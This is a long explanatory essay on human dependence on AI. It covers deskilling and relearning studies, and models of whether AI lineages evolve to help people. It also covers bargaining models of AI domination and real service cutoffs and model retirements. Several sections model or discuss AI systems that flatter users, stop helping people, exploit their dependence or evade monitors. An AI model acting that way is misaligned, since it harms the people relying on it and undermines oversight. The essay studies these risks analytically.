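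Those tasks were artificial, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for deference in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations by whether the AI might be distorting the user's beliefs and whether the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

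Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, including emojis, and how many hours to wait. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users gave a thumbs-up to the problematic conversations more often than to others.

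Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from deskilling. Someone who has lost the skill of navigating by the stars is hardly worse off if they have GPS, and someone who asks AI to write a difficult message may still be able to write it themselves. Transcripts don't show which users still have that ability. The study also counts conversations rather than people, so it can't distinguish a few users who defer constantly from many who do it once.

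People deferred to AI most often in personal matters, but the experiments on learning mostly tested mathematics, programming and reading. If handing difficult conversations over to AI makes people worse at having them, none of those experiments would have detected it.

### When does a lower score mean dependence?

Dependence is obligate only if a person cannot do the task without AI. Most of the declines and shortfalls in these studies are far less severe. The Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients, and the programmers who had used a chatbot still got half the quiz right. By contrast, the alga that had permanently lost the ability to make methionine without vitamin B12 did not grow at all when the vitamin was missing.

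Some lower scores may not reflect a loss of skill. Jolakoski and colleagues cite an OECD review of studies in which people performed better with generative AI, but did no better than others, and sometimes worse, once they lost access. Those who did no better than others had lost only the tool's help. Only those who did worse than the comparison group may have been harmed, and even then the cause could be reduced effort or a missed warm-up.

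A small decline can still matter if the work has to meet a standard. Suppose a hospital required its doctors to find adenomas in at least 25% of patients. The Polish group would have gone from passing to failing with a fall of six percentage points, even though they could still do most of the job. One unexpected test would not show whether they depended on AI. The hospital would need to know how they did without it after some warning and a little practice.

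Averages can also hide people who have become dependent. The junior patent lawyers showed no change on average because some had gained and others had fallen behind. If one person in 20 became unable to work without AI and everyone else improved slightly, the average might not change.

Beginners are the most likely to end up with no skill to fall back on, because people who delegate from the first day may never learn the skill, while experts who get rusty usually keep some of theirs. The evidence of harm is also strongest for beginners, though most of it comes from a few hours of practice or less. A student in Turkey who did badly on one exam, for example, had the rest of the year to catch up. No trial described here followed people through a whole course of training in which AI did most of the practice, so we don't yet know whether the early gaps close or keep growing.

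## Would lost human skills come back?

Someone who has let a skill lapse can usually get it back with practice, often in much less time than it took to learn. Relearning could be far harder for a society in which nobody has the skill any more, because nobody could teach it. Park and colleagues argue that losing skills to AI could be practically irreversible. They based their model on *Buchnera*, which cannot regain lost genes, but people can learn from one another.

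### Why dependence can be a trap

In their model, practice builds human capability, *H*, and delegation erodes it. People delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own or when others do.

While *K* is below 1, full skill and full dependence are both stable. If everyone is fully skilled and a few people start to delegate, the AI does the work worse than they would, so they stop, and practice restores whatever they had begun to forget. If everyone depends on AI and a few people try to work alone, the AI is much better than they are and everyone around them uses it, so they go back to delegating before they have learned much. A tipping point lies between these two states, and a population's starting position determines which one it ends up in.

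When *K* is 1 or more, the AI is at least as good as a fully skilled person, so nobody in the model has a reason to stop delegating. The skilled state is no longer stable, and any mixture of skill and delegation ends in full dependence. By the paper's measure, GPT-4 had already matched human experts on the US medical licensing exam in March 2023. If the model applied directly to medicine, doctors would eventually lose all their skill. But Park and colleagues warn that test scores may overstate what AI can do in practice, and the equations leave out doctors' legal and professional reasons to keep doing the work.

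The sharp fall in skill that Park and colleagues found near a *K* of 0.85 is less fundamental than the change at 1. It comes from simulations of 100 people who start with an average skill of 0.8, so any AI with a *K* above 0.8 is better than the typical person from the first step. When they solved the equations without random variation and started *H* at 0.95, skill stayed close to 1 for every *K* below 1. They attribute the collapse near 0.85 to random variation that pushes people past the tipping point. This is probably part of the explanation, but the people in the simulations also started with less skill, which put them closer to the tipping point.

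### Practice by accident and by rule

Park and colleagues also simulated people who sometimes have to work without AI. With *K* at 0.9 and an AI that never failed, average skill fell to 0.127. When the AI was unavailable 25% of the time, skill fell only to 0.346, because everyone practised during the failures. Frequent shortages can also preserve a function in the Black Queen equations, but they do so by favouring organisms that still have the gene.

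A rule that people must do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their final skill level from 0.159 to 0.305. The figure without the rule is higher than 0.127 because the AI in these runs also failed 5% of the time. The paper correctly describes the result as 92% more capability than without the rule, but people started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their skill. Even when they had to do 40% of their tasks without AI, they ended at only 0.528.

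*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a similar problem for firms. A more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the opportunities to practise it. In the paper's model, a worker can close at most a fixed share of the gap between their skill and the AI's in each period, and this share is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the AI's reliability. A worker whose AI works 99% of the time can therefore learn only about a twenty-fifth as fast as one whose AI works half the time.

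One objection is that people could use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When AI could do only one of them and people put all the saved time into the other, their combined capability rose slightly above its baseline. But both skills collapsed when AI could do both.

### What the data can support

The model's forgetting rates rest on weak evidence. Each comes from a single observation, and one of those observations doesn't measure forgetting. The Turkish students who practised with a chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had practised without AI, which shows that the chatbot users learned less. Park and colleagues treat this gap as a 17% loss of skill over four sessions.

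The rate for aviation has a different problem. Park and colleagues take a study in which 38% of pilots failed basic tests of whether they were keeping track of the flight, and convert this into a 38% fall in average capability. But the failure rate doesn't measure how much skill pilots lost, because a pilot may narrowly fail after losing very little skill or pass despite having lost some.

School results cover more people but have many possible causes. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began before the pandemic, but 17 of the 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes it. They also mention changes in curricula and populations, and accept that their analysis cannot show that technology caused the decline. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis"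 and say that existing evidence does not support the prediction of a sudden collapse.

### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. The main text gives recovery times of 28 to 77.8 time units, depending on *ε*, the small number that lets someone with no skill start learning. In the supplement, they estimate that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units.

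With the supplement's values (a learning rate, *α*, of 0.05 and an *ε* of 0.01) and no delegation, the equation for *H* gives about 92 units, not 2,000. The 2,000 figure is 1/(*αε*), the time it would take to reach full skill if people kept learning at their slow initial rate. But in this equation, learning speeds up as skill returns.

Recovery also takes about as long as the original loss. At the paper's usual forgetting rate of 0.03, skill falls from full to 5% after 100 time units of complete delegation, then returns to 95% after about 113 units of practice without AI. If the loss took a decade, recovery would take a little over 11 years.

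The rates fitted to school scores are much lower. If they are yearly rates, recovering from no skill to half would take about 350 years. But at those rates, a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of people's skill, so a loss that took centuries to reverse would also have taken centuries to develop.

Even 11 years may be too pessimistic, because the model makes learning a skill depend on already having some of it. Park and colleagues defend this by saying that nobody can learn calculus without algebra, but their equation makes learning calculus depend on already knowing some calculus, not algebra. Every child starts out unable to read, and most learn because someone teaches them. If the speed of learning depended only on how much was left to learn, getting from nothing to half would take 14 units instead of 92.

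The model represents teaching as *ε*, which Park and colleagues recommend keeping above about 0.10 with training programmes, written records and apprenticeships. But *ε* stays the same however few people still have the skill, so in the model a society with no experts can teach as well as one with thousands. The model is therefore probably too pessimistic about a person regaining a skill when surrounded by experts, and may be too optimistic about a society regaining one when it has no experts.

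### Giving up too soon

People can also get stuck relying on AI even in a model that lets them relearn a skill from nothing. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) assumes that people working without AI improve at a rate that depends only on how far they are from full skill. People decide whether to use AI mainly by copying others, and they are more likely to copy those who are doing better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and AI-assisted work is worth *b*, whoever does it.

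A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1. In the main example, once everyone relies on AI, they go back to working alone only if *b* falls below about 0.32. Someone who gives up AI has almost no skill at first, so their work is worth little, and they usually return to AI before anyone has a reason to copy them.

Suppose *b* is 0.6 and people reconsider their choice about once a week. Under the model's learning rule, someone who gave up AI would be doing better than AI users after about five weeks and would have made up for their early losses after about 11. People in the model could relearn the skill, but they stay dependent because they don't look that far ahead. Real people can plan for a few bad weeks, and an employer can pay them while they practise.

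The speed of relearning determines whether the population can return to working without AI. Doubling it raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people go back to working alone while AI is still fairly useful. The speed of forgetting doesn't change this threshold, but it affects how easily people become dependent in the first place. Lambiotte temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 0.6. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI after 15 weeks at the higher value, but stayed with AI after 17 weeks. When people forgot a quarter as fast, *b* had to stay high for about 37 weeks before they remained dependent.

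The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users sometimes ended up in opposite states. In one comparison, skill held by people who still worked without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by AI users, who would go on losing it.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, use a very similar learning rule. They assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because it starts to look alike. This gives people a reason to stop using AI when nearly everyone uses it, so AI with more varied output could make dependence harder to reverse. When people keep to one way of working for a long time, the population can split into experts and people with very little skill. Dependence is then easier to reverse, because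 the experts' work is still good enough that others want to copy them.

The trap disappears if people don't choose how much to delegate. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) treat the level of delegation as a fixed parameter and assume people can learn from practice however little skill they have. In their equation for human ability, skill recovers when delegation is low enough.

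None of these models accounts for teachers becoming scarcer as skills disappear, and nobody has tested their predictions about recovery on people who have relied on AI for years. Whether AI causes irreversible decline seems to be, as Jolakoski and colleagues put it, "an open empirical question".

### How quickly do people relearn?

Studies of people who stop practising after a course provide better evidence about individuals. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who did not use what they had learned lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months.

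Someone who has lost half of what they gained from training may need less than half of that training to regain it. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had spent eight hours learning to stitch under magnification. The students had to close a slit in a six-millimetre-wide silicone tube with 12 stitches. None had practised this for more than an hour in the year since the course.

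| | End of the course | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes |
| Median number of errors | 42 | 56 |
| Median quality score, out of 12 | 9 | 7 |

After a year without using the skill, the students had kept about 76% of the speed they gained on the course. They made one attempt of about half an hour, took a break of about five minutes, and on the next attempt were as fast as they had been a year earlier. Their quality score also improved but stayed below its earlier level, so a person who feels fluent again may still be doing worse work than before.

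Some of the decline may have come from the lack of a warm-up rather than from forgetting. The students had warmed up with six stitches before the earlier tests but not before the one a year later, so the second attempt may better show how much skill they had lost.

How people first learned may also affect how much they keep. Students taught by surgeons and those taught only by videos did about equally well at the end of the course, but over the next year the first group slowed down by about four minutes and the second by about nine. Schildt and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory, partly because all five students who dropped out had learned from videos. If it holds up, a test at the end of a course could miss a difference that matters years later.

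Other skills may disappear more completely. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* cites one review in which health workers had kept some of their skills when tested between four months and two years after training. Another reported that trainee orthopaedic surgeons who had learned keyhole shoulder surgery on a simulator had lost the skill completely after six months without using it.

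Most of this evidence comes from beginners, who may forget more than people with decades of experience. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few studies designed to isolate the loss of skill and little data on senior doctors. The stitching test was also fairly simple, and stitching may be a poor guide to skills such as diagnosis or writing. Still, these results give little reason to think that people can't relearn a skill they have forgotten. *AI as Teammate* considers deskilling the most straightforward to fix of the three harms it discusses, at least in principle, because people can resume the practice that AI replaced.

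This remedy does not work for someone who never learned the skill. They need the full training, and they need somebody to provide it.

### When nobody is left to teach

A person who lacks a skill that others still have is like a bacterium whose relatives have kept a gene it lost. A society can recover the skill if the people who still have it teach others. If nobody has it, someone has to work it out again.

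The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. Factories had last made it in the 1980s. When the government needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, it had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the product was not good enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that an impurity in one of the original ingredients was essential. Modern purification removed it, and the original workers had not known that it mattered.

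They eventually succeeded, so even a nearly complete loss of know-how can be reversed. But they had samples of the old material to compare with their own, some surviving records, and a government willing to pay for years of work. Better records alone might not have been enough, since nobody could have written down the importance of an impurity that nobody had noticed.

Records also fall short because people in skilled jobs rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words (Ide, 2025, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*). Even written instructions usually require some tacit knowledge to interpret. Beginners pick it up by working alongside experts.

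A country that has lost a skill can sometimes borrow experts from one that kept it. Britain's first Astute-class submarine was years late, partly because the country had let its design skills decline after the previous class. The builder got help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines. If every country had stopped designing them at the same time, nobody could have helped. Countries that all hand the same work to AI could end up in that position.

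A few remaining practitioners can make a large difference because each can teach several people. Suppose a hospital has two radiologists who can still read scans without AI, and each expert can train three beginners every five years. If nobody leaves, the hospital will have eight experts after five years and 32 after ten. If it started with none, it would have to find a teacher elsewhere. Experts retire, so a profession that stops training people may have only a few decades to recover this way.

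The practitioners also have to spend time with beginners. In Ide's economic model, automating entry-level work can slow the spread of skill even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The best experts need fewer assistants, so some beginners learn from less skilled experts and later pass on what they learned to other beginners.

AI may be able to do some of the teaching, since AI tutors have helped students in some trials. This could make it easier to rebuild a skill when people see the need in advance, or when AI has become too expensive for everyday work but they can still afford lessons. It would not help in an outage or after a provider had cut off a whole country, because the AI tutors would be unavailable too. People would then have to rely on whatever records and practitioners they had kept. The practitioners could do some urgent work at once, but anyone they trained would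 probably be ready too late to help with the emergency.

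## Does AI's need for people protect them?

People who have lost a skill and can't relearn it in time may still be safe if AI needs them too. The writer Samuel Butler suggested something like this in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He expected machines to eventually rule the world, with people living under them as horses and dogs live under us. But he thought they would probably "treat us kindly", because they would need people for building them, feeding them and "setting them right when they are sick".

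Butler took little comfort from this. He noted that machines would depend on people for survival only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the hopeful argument comes from people resigned to a "dishonourable" future. The comparison with animals is not very reassuring either, because a farmer who needs cattle has a reason to keep them alive and healthy but still decides how they live and when they die.

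Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey most laws without force, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them. Firms need workers, and wages give people most of their power as consumers. In power-dependence theory, this need gives ordinary people power over institutions. People can also vote, strike or boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much institutions' need for people matters, because nobody has seen a society without it.

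The closest example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which needs less from its citizens and can ignore them at less risk. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments could be in a similar position. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, so institutions can outlast some of the need that shaped them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power.

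### Why need is not enough

An AI system can need people without gaining anything by helping them. Suppose one system cures diseases, and a healthier population builds more data centres. Rival systems that helped nobody can run in those data centres too. The helpful system falls behind because it put resources into cures while its rivals used theirs to make more copies of themselves. Helping people is like a leaky function, because it benefits every AI system that depends on them.

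In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) show mathematically that shared benefits like these can't by themselves make helpful behaviour spread. It spreads only if people treat helpful systems better than unhelpful ones. Similarly, in the *E. coli* strains that fed each other, producing extra gave cells an advantage only when the benefit returned to them.

In the model, a lineage is a group of AI copies with the same policy, such as the copies of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either helps people, which uses up some of its resources, or puts all its resources into replication. The policy sets the share of copies that help, and each generation passes the policy on to the next. The AI doesn't have to care about people or plan ahead.

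Copies in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop all of them. If people then restore helpful copies more often than others, helping works like insurance, because a helpful lineage grows a little more slowly in normal times but loses less in a disaster.

Suppose helping uses 5% of a copy's resources, and a shared failure occurs in one generation out of 50. People then restore 90% of the helpful copies and 10% of the others, and no copy can recover alone. If no copies help, the lineage ends the 50 generations at 10% of the size it would have reached without the failure. If every copy helps, the lineage loses far fewer copies in the failure, but 49 generations of slower growth leave it at 7%. A mixed policy does best, with the lineage reaching 16% if 28% of the copies help.

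### How much help would evolve?

Lo and Zhao calculate the share of helpful copies, *f*, that gives a lineage the fastest growth in the long run. When people restore copies after failures but give no other rewards, the average growth rate per generation is

*p* log[(1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ + *f r h*ₕ] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *f c*)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
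- *c* is the share of its resources that a copy uses up by helping.
- *s* is how accurately people direct their repairs. They restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* is 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two probabilities.
- *h*ₕ is how many copies survive for each one that people restore, and *h*ₐ is how many survive per copy without human help.
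- *m* is how many copies an unhelpful copy leaves in a normal generation.

The first term covers failures and the second covers normal generations. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one near-total loss can undo many good generations. Setting the slope with respect to *f* to zero gives the best share:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*

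If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The first part is the value of helping as insurance. The second part is subtracted to account for repairs that go to unhelpful copies, and the third to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

In the example, *p* is 0.02, *c* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.9, so *r* is 0.8. The insurance value is 0.4 and misdirected repairs subtract 0.1225, leaving a share of about 0.28 if AI can't restore itself. If AI's capacity to restore itself is a fifth of the human capacity to restore it, the share falls to about 0.03. The share reaches zero when AI's capacity is about 23% of the human capacity, so AI can stop helping people while they are still much better at repairing it than it is at repairing itself. The table shows how the share changes with accuracy.

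| Accuracy of repairs, *s* | AI cannot restore itself | AI's capacity is a tenth of the human one | AI's capacity is a fifth of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Even if AI couldn't restore itself at all, people would have to be more than about 78% accurate for any helpfulness to evolve in this example. More reliable AI would also weaken the incentive. If a shared failure happened only once in 200 generations, the insurance would be worth too little for any helpfulness to evolve, even at the 90% accuracy that had produced a share of 28%.

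Small rewards in normal times can make a much larger difference. If *B* is the reward as a share of an unhelpful copy's normal output, every copy helps once *rB* is at least *c*. In the example, a reward of 6.25% is enough, as long as people direct it as accurately as they direct repairs. Such rewards may be more relevant to today's AI than restoration after disasters, because customers pay for useful services every day.

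But customers may reward AI for pleasing them even when that doesn't do them good, as Claude's users did when they gave extra thumbs-ups to problematic conversations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful and agreeable, so the danger is flattery more than a wish to dominate. In the model, rewarding flattery would count as poor accuracy.

### How AI comes to need people less

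A lineage could also spend resources on learning to restore itself. Lo and Zhao find that when this ability takes investment, the lineage shifts to it abruptly. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping brings in 16 times as much extra restoration as people provide for one copy (*r*/*c*, or 0.8 divided by 0.05). If a unit spent on self-repair brings in less than that, the lineage invests nothing in self-repair. Once it brings in more, the lineage stops helping and puts all its spending on protection into self-repair.

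AI can also come to need people less without improving. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, each copy gets less of it as the AI population grows. Suppose each copy's ability to repair itself starts at 5% of the help it gets from people. Once there are about four and a half times as many copies, that ratio reaches 23%, and helpfulness disappears.

The loss of human skills could have the same effect, although Lo and Zhao do not model this directly. If people forget how to repair AI systems, *h*ₕ falls. People would then become less useful to AI just as they became more dependent on it.

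### What people have to keep doing

Telling helpful AI from unhelpful AI takes effort, and everyone benefits if this checking makes AI more helpful. Careful checking is therefore a leaky function too. Lo and Zhao compare people who check carefully with people who restore AI indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally, only the careful group has the burden of checking, so it shrinks until AI has no reason to help anyone. Black Queen helpers persist only because they keep some of the benefit for themselves.

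Letting careful people keep some of the benefit may not be enough to make checking worthwhile either. Suppose they are 90% accurate and everyone else restores AI at random. In the example, about 69% of people would have to be careful before AI became helpful. Below that level, a careful person gains nothing from checking, however large their private share of the benefit. Above it, more checking leads to more help, which makes checking more worthwhile. The same society could therefore end up with everyone checking or nobody checking, depending on how many people checked at the start.

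The least convincing assumption in this part of the model is that people inherit carefulness. A government can tax everyone to pay a few trained inspectors, and a company can check its own systems because it would be liable for the damage. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

An appendix asks whether people would stay able to manage without AI. Independence reduces the number of children people have in normal times, but when AI fails, only independent people have any. The share of independent people that selection favours is

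*p*ₕ/*c*ₕ

up to a maximum of 1, where *p*ₕ is the chance of such a failure in a human generation and *c*ₕ is the proportion by which independence reduces the number of children. If the chance is 3% and independence reduces the number by 30%, only 10% of people stay independent.

The appendix adds that people need this independence to restrict harmful AI. Everyone benefits from that protection, but selection in the model favours independence only because it helps independent people get through failures themselves. Selection can therefore produce too little independence to restrict AI. When failures are rare, AI has less reason to help people, and people also have less reason to prepare for life without it.

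### Would it help people enough?

Even if some copies of an AI keep helping people, the others may do more harm than the helpful ones do good. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies raise human population growth, that unhelpful ones lower it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. If the two effects are equally large and AI's influence has no limit, at least half of the copies must help for the human population to keep growing, so the 28% in the example would be too few. If a helpful copy did three times as much good as an unhelpful one did harm, 25% would be enough.

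When AI can't restore itself at all, people have some protection even if AI helps them too little. As their numbers fall, they restore fewer systems, so each shared failure cuts AI back further. This reduces AI's harm and gives people a chance to recover. Under the model's assumptions, AI can't drive the human population to zero. Butler's guess holds in a limited sense, since people survive but may go through repeated declines.

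That protection disappears if AI can grow quickly without people. A declining human population then carries out fewer repairs, which makes AI less helpful and speeds up the decline. A growing population has the opposite effect. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. In one of these runs, five shared failures in the first human generation slowed AI down and gave people time to multiply. In another run, with only one early failure, AI grew so fast that the human population headed towards zero.

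Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values without rewards or self-repair. AI became helpful enough in 2.4% of them, and a reward of 20% in normal times raised this to 36.4%. The ranges of values are guesses and nobody has measured how often such failures happen, so these percentages are not forecasts.

Population growth is also a poor measure of how well AI treats people. Birth rates usually fall as countries get richer, so AI that made people's lives much better might count as harmful in this model. Conversely, people could be as numerous as farm animals and have as little say in their lives. The model also does not explain how AI would change birth or death rates.

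### Does AI evolve like this?

The insurance argument works only if some copies in a lineage help while others don't. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they may all behave alike. In another appendix to their paper, Lo and Zhao find that in this case either every copy helps or none does. With the numbers in the example, none helps, even if AI can't restore itself. The 28% figure therefore depends entirely on copies acting independently.

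People would also have to decide which copies to restore. After an ordinary outage, a company usually brings a whole service back at once without checking how each copy behaved. Customers can still switch to a better service, but they would be choosing between lineages rather than between individual copies.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, question whether AI has lineages in the required sense. Developers copy ideas from their rivals and sometimes replace a design completely, so a new model's design may come as much from a competitor as from its predecessor. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose traits such as docility. People can therefore deliberately select for helpful AI, without waiting for a disaster to make helpfulness an advantage.

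Dan Hendrycks had already replied to this kind of objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competitive pressure makes developers choose what succeeds, which may not be what they would prefer, so their choices amount to natural selection. He is partly right, but success depends on the rules of the competition. A developer who loses customers or breaks the law by releasing a harmful model has a reason to make a safer one. Boudry and Friederich do agree that AI could be very dangerous if it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

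Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Today's commercial AI is closer to the breeder scenario, and Lo and Zhao's model is more useful for ecosystem scenarios.

Selection may also be too slow to matter while developers are still in charge. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao removed a penalty on unhelpful behaviour and a reward for helpful behaviour. AI lineages then took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach the newly favoured share. A developer could retrain a model many times in a year. AI that redesigned itself might also change faster, since it could make useful improvements deliberately and pass them on, according to a press release about *Evolvable AI* from the Hungarian research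 network HUN-REN.

### Bargaining with AI

Other models of mutual dependence leave out competition between lineages. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses equations in which people and AI benefit each other while governance limits conflict. Of the starting points tested on a grid, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. AI usually dominated when it was highly developed at the start. These simulations illustrate what the equations can do and are not estimates for the real world. Without competing lineages, they also can't show whether helpful AI would lose out to unhelpful AI.

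Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats people and AI as two parties dividing a stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them at most what their cooperation is worth to it. Suppose people need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI could produce 70% as much without them as with them, their cooperation would be worth 30% of the total, so a deal that met their needs would be possible. If it could produce 90% as much without them, it would offer at most 10%, which is less than they need. In this model, AI's overall ability matters only if it also reduces AI's need for people.

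Even an AI that needs people may give them a bad deal. In a negotiation, each side can insist only on what it would have if talks failed, and for people this could be less than they had before AI. If AI had already outbid them for land and energy, for example, they might accept terms that left them poorer than if it had never existed. People are in a stronger position if they can impose large enough losses on AI, but Mohseni expects those losses to matter less as AI becomes more productive.

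Whether AI's need for people protects them also depends on which people it needs. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Here people are the suppliers, so the competition that protected the customer in the earlier pricing example works against them. A single group that controlled something AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, could bargain successfully. Everyone else would then depend on how that group treated them.

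Mohseni argues that once AI no longer needs people and people can't threaten it, they will stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about their welfare. He accepts that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone if it wants nothing they have, but an AI with open-ended goals could use their land, energy and materials.

Caring AI would also face competition from AI that kept everything for itself. If a caring system left 20% of its resources to people and monitors caught half of the selfish systems, each one caught would have to lose at least 40% of its resources to cancel out the advantage of being selfish. With smaller penalties, selfish systems would spread. Lo and Zhao's result is similar. In both models, helpful AI lasts only if people can identify it and treat it better.

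Mohseni also answers the objection that very unequal partnerships can last in nature, as the one between cells and their mitochondria has. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. Butler used horses to picture our future under machines, and most of the horses and mules in the United States likewise disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

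## What would make dependence on AI safe?

People who depend on AI have more options than horses, which could not look for another employer. How much those options help depends on who might exploit their dependence. The company that sells the AI could raise its price or let the service get worse. A government could order the company to stop serving people. An AI system with aims of its own might one day use people's need for it to get something they would otherwise refuse. A cheaper rival protects customers from a company that overcharges, but not from a government that can order both companies to stop. The six questions about suppliers can therefore have different answers for each threat.

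### Who can cut people off?

An AI company can choose whom it serves. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's paid direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which sells coding tools, said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf.

Governments can cut off many more people at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor.

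Access began to return on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Customers had no part in the dispute and could do nothing to end it. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so most probably lost some quality rather than the whole service.

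The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic probably could not tell quickly enough which of its customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. Such checks would make commercial AI even more excludable, because a government could cut off foreigners without affecting its own citizens, who are best placed to object.

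Some customers also worry about the seller's power. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, PBS reported. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, Fortune (2026) reported.

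A company that can set conditions on how an army uses its tools has some power over that army, whether or not the conditions are good. But Anthropic lost the business by insisting on its conditions, so it is hard to call this exploitation.

### When the service changes

Most users are more likely to lose a particular model than to lose AI altogether. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this could be hundreds of thousands of people.

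This keeps happening. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). OpenAI also gave a month's notice that it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes on 11 December. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), argues that people depend on one of them for work, education and accessibility.

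Businesses that build on these models can also lose their own work. In October 2026, OpenAI shut off 17 models for developers, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples (Digital Matters, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026). One was an early version of GPT-4o, which developers could use for only eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

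Providers also change how much people can use their AI systems. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, after some had been running its coding tool almost continuously.

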